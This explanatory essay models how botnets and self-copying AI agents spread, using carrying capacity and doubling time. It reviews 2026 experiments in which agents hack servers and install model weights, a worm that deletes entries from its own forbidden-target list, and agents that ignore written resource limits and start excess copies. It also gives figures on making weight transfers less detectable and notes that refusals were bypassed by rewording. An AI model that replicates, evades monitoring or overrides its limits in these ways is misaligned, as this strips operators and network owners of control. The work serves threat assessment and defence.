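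Competition reduces the benefit of limiting a miner's load. In the first example, if rivals also remove the miner at a rate of 0.08 per day regardless of its load, the best choice becomes full load. A miner that is likely to be removed soon anyway gains little from avoiding the owner's suspicion. Sharing the machine with a rival has a similar effect, because the owner reacts to the combined load and the rival gets part of the benefit of any restraint. But reliably shutting rivals out makes restraint worthwhile. The same trade-off would apply to AI systems that compete for paid work on stolen machines.

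Attackers who want more than processor time also have reason to limit their mining. In an August report on attacks against AI infrastructure, Microsoft (2026) described intruders who stole secrets from a LiteLLM gateway, a server that passes requests to language models, and also installed a miner there. A heavy mining load could have exposed the theft, just as the accidental fork bomb in the litellm package exposed that attack.

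### How far the comparison with parasites holds

The comparison with parasites requires a cause of death that depends on load, and owners provide one when they remove malware from slow machines. But owners react only to load they notice. The miner Microsoft described can run at full speed whenever the computer is idle, while a parasite usually can't time its demands on its host to avoid notice. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for 16 idle hours a day uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours daily, and the owner may never notice a slowdown. Pausing the miner when the owner returns therefore does much more to protect the operators' income than to reduce the owner's electricity bill.

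For botnets, the comparison with parasites has a different weakness, because a parasite loses a dead host for good but a botnet can reinfect a restarted router. Griffioen found that routers stayed infected for an average of 12 hours, and that when the same variant returned, it took an average of 1.5 hours. A botnet that could rely on returning this quickly would hold the router almost 90% of the time, so its operator would have little reason to avoid causing restarts.

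The malware seemed to cause many of the device restarts. On one provider's network, MASUTA lasted an average of 32 minutes before the device restarted and MIORI 106 minutes, while Hajime lasted nine times as long as the average for that network. Griffioen attributes the short infections to some incompatibility between the malware and the devices. Heavy load may have contributed, but the study did not measure it.

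Internet providers and the police remove malware because it harms other people. They may remove a botnet that puts almost no load on a camera if it attacks a well-known website. Each copy's risk of removal then depends on what the whole botnet does, however little load that copy creates.

### Whether competition reduces the total harm

Botnets like Mirai do most of their harm through denial-of-service attacks, in which many devices flood a target with traffic. In September 2016, Mirai hit the journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. If 200,000 to 300,000 devices took part, each sent 2 to 3 megabits per second. At that rate, 300 to 500 devices can fill a connection of one gigabit per second, which is more than many small sites have. A botnet hundreds of times smaller than Mirai could therefore harm such a site.

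Dividing the devices among competing operators protects large targets better than small ones. An operator with a tenth of Mirai's devices could not have repeated the attack on Krebs, but the 810 devices MASUTA had before its sudden growth would have been enough to take a small site offline. Operators also used some of their capacity to attack each other. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted the control servers into 93 groups and found that Mirai botnets had attacked 26 of them.

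Large attacks continued after the original botnet lost its lead. On 21 October 2016, one of the botnets that had overtaken it attacked Dyn, a company that translated website names into addresses, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Competition also encourages operators to look for devices that nobody else has infected, and each new class of devices raises the total number that malware can infect.

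A botnet that beats its rivals can do more harm than several competing ones. By October 2025, a botnet called Aisuru had "steadily outcompeted virtually all other" botnets of its kind and held an estimated 300,000 devices, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Mirai held about as many in September 2016. But Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports an attack in October 2025 of 29.7 terabits per second, or about 100 megabits per second for each device. That was nearly 50 times the size of Mirai's 2016 attack on the Krebs on Security website, mostly because each device had far more bandwidth.

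In March 2026 an international operation took down the control servers of Aisuru and three other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to Apostol's *4 Major Botnets Dismantled* (2026). Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers were still active afterwards, but that the reported infrastructure had more than doubled from its pre-takedown level. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* describes the operators scrambling to recover. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* reports that, at almost the same time, researchers at Nokia Deepfield were documenting a new Mirai variant that infected exposed devices and removed other malware from them.

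Seizing control servers does not repair the infected devices, so the carrying capacity, K, stays the same and another botnet can infect them. Patching devices, as Deutsche Telekom did, lowers K for every botnet that relies on the same weakness.

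## Language models that copy themselves between GPU servers

A botnet program is small enough to run on a camera or a router, but a working copy of a language model requires the model's weights, usually tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and a GPU with enough memory to hold them. A model cannot normally read its own weights, but as Hintze points out, an agent (here, a language model that can run commands on a computer) can copy the file that contains them and start a second instance. In 2026, two research groups tested how far such agents could spread between machines.

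### The size of one copy

The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage that each one takes. At 2 bytes each, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters needs

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB

on disk, and as much again in GPU memory while it runs. In bits, the unit for network speeds, 54 GB is 432 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, carries it in about 7 minutes. At 20 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home connection, it takes 6 hours.

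Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces all of these figures in proportion:

| Storage per parameter | Weights of a 27-billion-parameter model | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | Transfer at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (2 bytes) | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 8 bits | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |

Storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits limits it to 16 possible values, which usually makes the model slightly less accurate but lets it run on many more machines. A 27-billion-parameter model that needs a data-centre GPU at 16 bits, such as Nvidia's A100 with up to 80 GB of memory, fits on a 24 GB gaming card at 4 bits. For a replicator that is short of hosts, compression therefore raises the carrying capacity, K, and speeds up each transfer.

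The GPU also needs working memory for the text the model is processing. This memory grows with the length of the text, and compressing the weights does not reduce it. However, one loaded model can serve several agents at once, so there can be more agents than copies of the weights.

### Palisade's experiment

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the skills needed for replication separately, in a set of tasks called RepliBench. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in May 2026 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). It told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the model. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

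| Model in control | Where it ran | Weights it had to install | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100 GPUs | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 GPU | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 GPU | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 GPU | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
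| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The agents running on Claude and GPT could not reach those models' own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen's instead. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, but each success produced a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, so the 81% is not a rate of self-replication. Qwen would have to make the next copy itself, and it succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. After the first generation, a population that Claude started would therefore grow at Qwen's rate. The 81% is better evidence of what an open model could do if it became as skilled as Claude Opus 4.6. Skill was improving quickly, as Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had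 succeeded in 6% of its attempts.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a server on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, and used it as the starting point for an attack on a different target. The success rate fell from 19% in the first stage to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The break-ins did not become less successful. The agents gained full control of the target in 64% of the first-stage runs and in about 95% of the later ones, but they rarely managed to install a working copy afterwards:

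| Stage | Servers under the agent's full control | Servers with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9 |
| 2 | 107 | 10 |
| 3 | 90 | 6 |

In many runs the agent never started the helper agent meant to do the copying. When the helper did start, failures usually happened because transfers timed out or because there was more text than the model could process at once.

Qwen3.5-122B's weights are about 119 GB, roughly one byte per parameter, and the agents got them onto the target in 47 of the 85 runs in which they had found the files. Qwen3.6-27B, which has a smaller file, succeeded in all 27. But Claude Opus 4.6 got the same 119 GB onto the target in all 35 of its runs, so a more capable agent could overcome the obstacle of file size.

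These runs are a weak test of bandwidth because the attacker and target were separate containers on the same physical server. In a further run over real networks, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. This run shows that data-centre connections are fast enough for a model of that size, but a success rate can't be estimated from a single successful chain.

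The difficulty of copying hardly matters for some harms, because an attacker who controls a server can steal or delete its data without installing a language model on it. In the three stages with Qwen3.5-122B, the agents took full control of 227 servers but made only 25 working copies. For data theft and deletion, the harmful population size is one, as it was for the litellm malware.

### Growth and the supply of GPU servers

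Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose that every copy makes one attempt an hour, always has a fresh target, and succeeds with probability p. The population then grows by a factor of 1 + p each hour, and its doubling time in hours is

ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

The population would double in about 2.4 hours at a success rate of 33%, 4 hours at 19% and 12 hours at 6%. Refusals would slow this growth. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of its 124 first-stage runs, although Air and colleagues found that rewording the request could get past refusals. Even the fastest growth would be much slower than that of Code Red, which doubled in about 23 minutes, or SQL Slammer, which doubled in about 6 seconds.

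Air and colleagues argue that this is still too fast for manual responses, citing a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. With a doubling time of 2.4 hours, ten days would allow 100 doublings, but the population would run out of hosts long before then. If 10,000 suitable servers were within reach, the copies would occupy them all after about 13 doublings, or 32 hours.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to find servers, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. A suitable server must be reachable from the internet, have a weakness the model can exploit, and have enough free disk space and GPU memory. The agents in the experiment started with the target's address. A copy that tried random addresses at Code Red's rate of 11 per second would take about 11 hours on average to hit one of 10,000 servers, much longer than it would take to install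 itself. A faster search or a ready-made list of addresses would shorten the delay. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and, as with Code Red, having fewer vulnerable hosts slows growth as well as lowering K.

### Whether the transfers would give the agents away

According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, expects that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers, and that nobody could then shut it down. Security specialists doubt that this would work on a well-run network. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences by attacking them, compared Palisade's targets to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on networks with even moderate monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving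 hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic, and that the most powerful models need too many resources to spread the way a small computer worm does.

An agent could make its transfers less conspicuous by slowing them down. Sending 54 GB over a day takes a steady 5 megabits per second, or 1.25 if the model is compressed to 4 bits per weight. But each copy takes a day to arrive, so the population can double at most about once a day, which gives defenders much more time. A monitor that adds up the data each machine sends would still detect the 54 GB total.

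Air and colleagues accept that large transfers, new model servers and unusual GPU use are detectable in principle, but say that in practice they are easy to confuse with normal work, because organisations that run GPU servers often move large models between them. This is a good reply for a company that develops AI, but less convincing for a hospital or a bank that has one GPU server and rarely changes the model on it. In some runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first server. In that case, no large file leaves the infected machine, and the new host's traffic looks like an ordinary download.

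Capable models are also getting smaller. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B and ran on one GPU instead of two. It succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 19% for the larger model, though with fewer than 50 attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-35B never succeeded, but its successor of the same size did in 13% of attempts. Size therefore remains an obstacle to copying for the largest models at any given time, but it is less and less of an obstacle for models of a given skill level.

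### The Toronto worm and borrowed inference

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions described a worm that uses an open language model to work out how to attack each machine it meets (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The model fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the researchers found that most copies of the worm do not need the model's weights. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras. On average, it installed working copies on 20.4 of the machines, or 61.8%.

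Only five of the 33 machines were designated as GPU hosts. On the others, the worm installed just its own program, which needs little space, and the copy sent its inference requests to a machine with a GPU. The worm was designed to pass requests to another GPU host if one was overloaded or unavailable.

GPUs limited how much reasoning all the copies could do together, while the number of infected machines depended on how many the worm could break into. An infected camera with no GPU of its own still counts as a host. If inference is scarce, the copy on the camera waits longer for answers but survives, as a copy of SQL Slammer could on a nearly full link.

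On the study's equipment, GPU memory limited how many requests the model could handle at once. A GPU with 80 GB could handle about three, and one with 96 GB about six. The extra 16 GB allowed three more requests, which suggests that each used about 5 GB of working memory and that the model and its software took up most of the rest.

A shortage of GPUs slows the spread by an amount that is easy to estimate. Let f be the share of infected machines that have a usable GPU, and c the number of requests that one GPU can handle at once. If each copy makes one request at a time, it can reason for a fraction

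f × c

of the time, up to a maximum of 1. With GPUs in 5 of 33 machines, f is about 0.15. Copies could then reason about 45% of the time if each GPU handled three requests, and about 91% if it handled six. If only one machine in a hundred had a GPU that handled three requests, the figure would be 3%, and the worm would spread about 33 times more slowly than with unlimited inference. It could still reach the same machines in the end.

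The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the hundreds of model requests each target required. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then levelled off. A fixed supply of inference would produce linear growth, as a saturated processor does for a fork bomb, and each run was limited to about ten simultaneous requests. But the few copies running early on probably did not use all ten. Another likely reason is that the worm infected the easier machines first, leaving harder targets for the later, more numerous copies.

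Copies also shared information. Each reserved a target before attacking it, so no two worked on the same machine, and skipped machines that already had a copy. The Morris worm had no reliable way to do this.

### How far the Toronto result carries over

Every machine in the network had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, none had active defences, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues describe this density of weak machines as artificial. The 61.8% is therefore a share of vulnerable, undefended machines, and the share of an ordinary company's machines would be lower. However, the worm was not designed to hide, and its model was a fairly small one from 2025.

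The worm did not reach all 33 machines within the week, because its model was not skilled enough. Of 954 attempts, 306 produced a working copy, and most of the failures came before the worm had full control of the target. K therefore depended on the model's skill as well as on the network. A single patch could reduce K for Code Red, but the Toronto worm could exploit many different weaknesses. Some of these became public only after its model had been trained, and it learned about them from published advisories. Patching one flaw would protect only the machines with no other weakness the worm could exploit.

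Defenders can reduce K if they use the same skill first. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, says that AI can also help find and fix such weaknesses.

Guan and colleagues call the threat "self-sustaining", meaning that the worm runs its model on the machines it captures. In the 15 main runs, the designated GPU hosts had no real GPUs, and all the worm's reasoning ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the network. In a second test, with real GPUs, the worm started with full access to each GPU host and had to set up the model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Installing only the worm's own program worked in 30 of 32. The results make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but in no run did the worm use captured GPUs to run the reasoning for further infections.

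If the worm lost every GPU host, its remaining copies would still occupy their machines but could not plan an attack until they regained access to a model. The study's claim that the worm would survive the loss of any group of infected machines cannot be true in that case. Defenders with little time should therefore clean or disconnect the GPU hosts first, even if these hosts are a small minority. In the main runs, the machine where the infection had started was an even simpler target, because all requests travelled through it.

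### Agents that start more copies than they need

Agents can also multiply on machines they are allowed to use. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran agents as services on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many machines. An agent received more requests than it could handle and had to bring its load back to normal. The instructions did not mention copying, but the agent had permission to start more copies of itself. Three copies were enough, and the researchers counted any more as overuse. They tested 21 models, ten times each.

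Claude Sonnet 4 started two extra copies in every trial. Qwen-2.5-72B started 6.6 on average and exceeded the limit in all ten trials. GPT-4o exceeded the limit in only one trial, but it started at least 11 of its 38 copies in that trial. A low average can therefore obscure a rare run that would start enough copies to fill a cluster.

In a second scenario, the agent had to keep its service available while an outside process kept reducing the number of copies. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never overused resources in the first scenario, did so in nine of ten trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash started 90 copies in its ten trials. The only lasting solution was to create a new deployment, a separately managed group of copies that the outside process did not touch. The agents had instructions to keep the service running whatever happened, with no set maximum, so the results are evidence of poor judgement about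 how much is enough rather than of a wish to survive.

The resources a copy needed depended heavily on the model. A copy of an open model had four data-centre GPUs and 256 GB of ordinary memory. A closed model ran on its developer's servers and was accessed over the internet, so a copy needed no GPU and only 32 GB of memory. A cluster can hold many more copies that use a closed model, but the developer can stop them all at once by cutting off access.

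*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists disregard of resource quotas among the risks of self-replication. The report covers the second scenario, but its table contains the same results for the same 21 models, so it does not independently confirm them.

### Limits in the instructions and limits in the system

Zhang and colleagues also added a sentence to the first scenario's instructions that forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. With this restriction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer copied itself in any trial. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, still copied itself in nine trials and made more than three copies in seven. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models obeyed, but their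 table shows Sonnet 4 copying itself in every trial.

When the instructions also threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. A difference of one trial in ten is no evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the agent tends to ignore restrictions when its survival is at stake. The rise in overuse from none to two trials is only slightly stronger evidence.

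The restriction appeared only in the models' instructions, and the cluster did nothing to enforce it. The experiment therefore shows that some models ignore a written restriction, but not that they can exceed an enforced quota. Kubernetes administrators can limit the number of running containers in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, and the system will not start more than that number. The process in the second scenario reduced only the original deployment, so an agent could avoid it by creating another. In the command logs that Zhang and colleagues published, however, the new deployments were in the same namespace as the old one, so a quota on the namespace would have counted them all, much as a limit on a Linux control group covers its subgroups.

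Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large companies have stricter access controls than the cluster used in their experiments. They argue that many individual developers and small teams lack such controls, and that future models might find ways around even strict ones. Their experiments don't directly support either claim, but the first is plausible because access controls work only if someone has set them up.

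In the Toronto study, Guan and colleagues restricted the worm's attacks with a list of forbidden addresses in its own code, which the agent could edit, and a firewall outside the simulated machines, which it could not access. On several occasions the agent found the list and deleted the address of its next target, but the firewall blocked those attacks.

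## Language models spread across cheap home devices

A language model that needs a data-centre GPU can run on only a small share of the internet's machines. Cheap home devices are much more common (Mirai had infected 600,000 of them at its peak), but a typical one has too little memory for a capable model. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on hardware such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, though perhaps with a doubling time of days.

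The study includes three separate experiments, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists as follows:

| Experiment | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running one model across 15 Android TV boxes | Google's Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Setting up inference on different kinds of hardware | A model with 9 billion parameters | Worked on 8 of 9 hardware types |
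| Copying between 8 emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai | Reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

No run combined all three. The TV boxes are evidence about memory and speed, and the other two experiments are evidence about skill.

Skill at setting up inference matters because home devices vary. A conventional worm works only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for, while Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator to work out for itself how to run on unfamiliar ones. The replicator's success rate may also improve from one generation to the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In Palisade's chain of copies, by contrast,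 success had fallen with each stage. Notes can accumulate across generations even though exact copies of a model's weights cannot evolve.

### Splitting a model across 15 boxes

Each TV box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a 26-billion-parameter model take up 13 GB, so each box must hold

13 GB / 15 ≈ 0.87 GB

At 8 bits the share is 1.7 GB. At 16 bits it is nearly 3.5 GB, which leaves very little for Android itself.

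At 4 bits per weight, the model would fit on fewer than fifteen TV boxes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, found about 3 GB free on a 4 GB board that was already controlling part of a house. If each TV box had that much free, five could hold the weights.

Pooling memory in this way slows the model down. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token must pass through all the model's layers in order. One way to split the model is to give each box a few consecutive layers. The first box runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The next token cannot start until the current one has been through all 15 boxes, so 14 of them are idle at any moment. Adding more boxes adds memory but does not produce text any faster.

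The alternative is to divide every layer among all the devices. They can then calculate at the same time, but within each layer they must exchange partial results before any of them can continue. *Transformer Inference Arithmetic* (kipply, 2022) works out how long this communication takes. It takes far longer over a home network than between GPUs in the same server.

The 15 boxes took about 2.6 seconds per token. Findley (2026) ran a Gemma 4 model of the same size 13 times as fast on a single old server without a GPU (*Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*). Splitting the model across boxes accounts for only part of this difference, because even an old server has much more powerful processors than a TV box.

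According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the study used Gemma4-26B-A4B. This model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 4 billion. All 26 billion still have to be in memory. This suits a group of TV boxes, which can pool their memory more easily than their speed. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need more than six times as much calculation per token.

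### Seven hours for 10,000 tokens

At 0.39 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take

10,000 / 0.39 ≈ 25,600 seconds ≈ 7.1 hours

and a million tokens take about 30 days. In a day, the boxes can produce about 34,000 tokens.

An agent also has to process the output of the commands it runs. Saxton's board and Findley's server both processed input text about three times as fast as they generated new text. If the same ratio holds for the TV boxes, 10,000 tokens of command output would take another 2.4 hours to process. This delay severely limits a replicator that works by trial and error, like the Toronto worm, which made hundreds of model requests per target.

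Sending the weights over a typical home connection would take about an hour and a half, so inference would limit growth before bandwidth did.

If each box holds a few layers, the group can handle several requests at once, each at a different box. In principle, total output could be up to 15 times higher if the boxes have enough working memory. The group could then attack several targets in parallel, but each line of reasoning would still proceed at 0.39 tokens per second.

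Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real copy would probably have to run across several homes, which would slow it further. Suppose each message between homes takes 50 milliseconds. If each box holds its own layers, 15 messages add 0.75 seconds to every token, and the speed falls to 0.30 tokens per second. If the boxes divide every layer, a model with 30 layers and two exchanges per layer adds at least 3 seconds to every token, and the speed falls to 0.18 tokens per second.

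### From slow inference to a doubling time of days

Slow inference alone could produce a doubling time of several days. Suppose that setting up one box takes 10,000 tokens, that a new copy needs n boxes, and that the parent copy works without a break at s tokens per second. Making a new copy then takes

n × 10,000 / s seconds

With n = 15 and s = 0.39, this is about 4.5 days. If every copy makes one more in that time, the population doubles every 4.5 days. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes.

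The table shows what would change with a smaller or faster model, if a million suitable boxes were within reach:

| Model | Boxes per copy | Tokens per second | Doubling time | Carrying capacity, K | Time to reach K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion parameters, as in the study | 15 | 0.39 | 4.5 days | 67,000 copies | 71 days |
| Same size, twice as fast | 15 | 0.78 | 2.2 days | 67,000 copies | 36 days |
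| Half the size, same speed | 8 | 0.39 | 2.4 days | 125,000 copies | 40 days |
| Half the size, twice as fast | 8 | 0.78 | 1.2 days | 125,000 copies | 20 days |

Doubling the speed halves the doubling time but leaves K unchanged. Halving the size nearly halves the doubling time and almost doubles K. The last row may be the most realistic for a smaller model, because a model with half as many parameters usually needs less calculation per token and is spread across fewer boxes.

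The weakest assumption in this estimate is that each box takes 10,000 tokens to set up. An agent that has set up one box could save its commands and reuse them on others of the same type. If the first box took 10,000 tokens and the other 14 took 1,000 each, a new copy would be ready in 17 hours. But if only 45% of set-ups succeed and a failed attempt uses as many tokens as a successful one, a new copy would take 9.9 days instead of 4.5. At a success rate of 84%, it would take 5.3 days, so good notes could nearly halve the doubling time. The estimate also leaves out the search for devices, which Air and colleagues thought was probably the main bottleneck for GPU servers.

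### How easily a split copy breaks

A model split across 15 boxes stops working if any one of them is missing. Owners unplug TV boxes, and home connections drop. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) identifies intermittently available hardware as one of the difficulties of running models across household devices. If each box is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together only

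0.95^15 ≈ 46%

of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 86%.

A copy can survive a restart because its weights can stay in the box's storage, unlike Mirai, which stayed only in working memory. Permanent losses are more serious because a group of boxes that has lost part of its model cannot run the model to work out how to replace that part, much as the Toronto worm could not plan attacks without a GPU host. Another copy could help, or some boxes could hold duplicates of others' shares, but duplicates use memory, which lowers K.

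Without such repairs, defenders could stop the growth by removing about 1% of the boxes each day. A population that doubles every 4.5 days grows by about 17% per day, but if a copy fails when it loses any of its 15 boxes, removals at that rate destroy copies as fast as new ones form. A botnet whose devices work independently could easily survive the same losses.

Owners might not notice the model, though. If the boxes hold separate layers and together handle one request at a time, each is busy only about a fifteenth of the time, which might be too little to slow it noticeably. The miner that Microsoft described, by contrast, had to pause whenever the owner returned.

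### The number of boxes and the harm they could do

Botnets are evidence of how many cheap TV boxes can run unwanted software. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reports that security firms working with Japan's National Police Agency disrupted a botnet of more than 1.3 million devices in over 200 countries. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports that one account held by another botnet's operators had more than 450,000 active devices on 28 September 2026.

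At 15 boxes per copy, 1.3 million boxes would be enough for about 87,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) names a hardware manufacturer, Videostrong, as the developer and operator of the 1.3-million-device botnet. A model spreading by itself would not start with a manufacturer's access, so the figure is not a forecast of how far it could spread. Some of the devices may also have less than 4 GB of memory. On each infected box, GreedyRat already runs six to eight programs that sell bandwidth, so a model might have to compete with them for memory too.

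Some harms require a population far smaller than any of these figures. Going by Mirai's traffic in 2016, 300 to 500 devices can take a small website offline. That many devices could run 20 to 33 split copies, and a population starting from one copy and doubling every 4.5 days would reach that size in about three weeks. Mirai had 834 devices after one minute. Slow inference would therefore give defenders much more time, but it would not weaken the attack, because flooding a website with traffic needs almost no reasoning. The limited supply of boxes would not prevent the attack either.

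Slow inference would give more protection against harms that require a lot of reasoning. If breaking into a well-defended company took a million tokens, one copy would need a month, and the company could change its systems in the meantime. More copies would shorten that time only if they could work on different parts of the task in parallel.

### What the copying test leaves out

The copying test ran behind a firewall on eight cloud machines running an Android emulator. An agent started on one machine and had to find the others, copy its program to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle. It succeeded in four of five trials, which are too few for a precise success rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from under a third to nearly 100%. Smaller models completed individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

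The emulated devices did not require a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

A more important limitation is that GLM-5.2, the model directing the copying, was too large for the emulated devices and ran on a separate server. It therefore cannot have copied itself onto those devices, just as Claude installed Qwen rather than itself in Palisade's experiment. Someone could also have stopped the whole population at that server, whereas Zhou and Freeman's main concern is that a replicator on home devices would have no single point at which it could be stopped. Saxton quotes their acknowledgement of this gap: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

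Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, a version of Linux, went further. According to Nolan, he wrote that the researchers had set up their test to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the headline". Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target machines were unprotected. The lack of a login on those machines is a strong reason not to use the results to forecast real infections. The instructions to spread matter less, because a criminal could give a model the same instructions, but they do mean the test is not evidence that a model would start copying itself without being told to.

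According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, considered the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems". Malware such as Mirai has already spread across home devices, but a program that can work out for itself how to use a device its author had never seen would be new.

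### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate is that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. In early December 2026, it was unclear whether any small model had already done so. A direct test would put a newer model of that size in charge of the same eight machines. Running the model on the devices themselves would be a harder test and closer to the threat Zhou and Freeman describe.

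Palisade's results from May offer some indirect support, because Qwen3.6-27B, which is within the size limit, copied itself in a third of its attempts. But its target was a server with a powerful GPU, which may have been easier for the model to set up than an Android device.

If the forecast is right, small models will have the skill to replicate, but limited memory and speed will still slow them down. A 26-billion-parameter model would need several TV boxes and take hours to produce 10,000 tokens. The number of copies would grow much faster if a model small enough to run on one box acquired the same skill.

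In Saxton's home test, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters took up 768 MB at 4 bits and wrote about 13 tokens per second, 33 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes. At that speed, it would produce 10,000 tokens in 13 minutes. But when Saxton gave it a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for anything else, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. The 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB and did not fit in the 3 GB that was free. One board and six prompts are too few to judge small models in general, but they illustrate the trade-off that a replicator on home devices would face between a model small enough to fit on one device and a more reliable one.

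## Software that pays for its own servers

The agents in Palisade's experiment broke into their servers, and a model on home TV boxes would be using other people's hardware. A program can also rent a server. Money is then its most important resource, because it buys memory, processor time, bandwidth and electricity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an AI system able to acquire cryptocurrency can, in effect, acquire resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, so a program can use a wallet without proving who it is.

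### Rent, surplus and doubling time

A copy survives if its income covers its running costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts among these costs. To reproduce, a copy also needs a surplus. Let y be its monthly income, c its monthly running costs and F the set-up cost of a new copy, including any money the new copy starts with. If a copy saves its whole surplus, it can pay for another after

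F / (y − c)

months. If both copies then start saving from zero, this is also the doubling time. Copies that pool their savings grow faster, because no money sits idle while one copy waits to afford a server. Together, N copies can buy N(y − c)/F new ones a month, which gives exponential growth with a doubling time of

ln 2 × F / (y − c)

or about 30% less.

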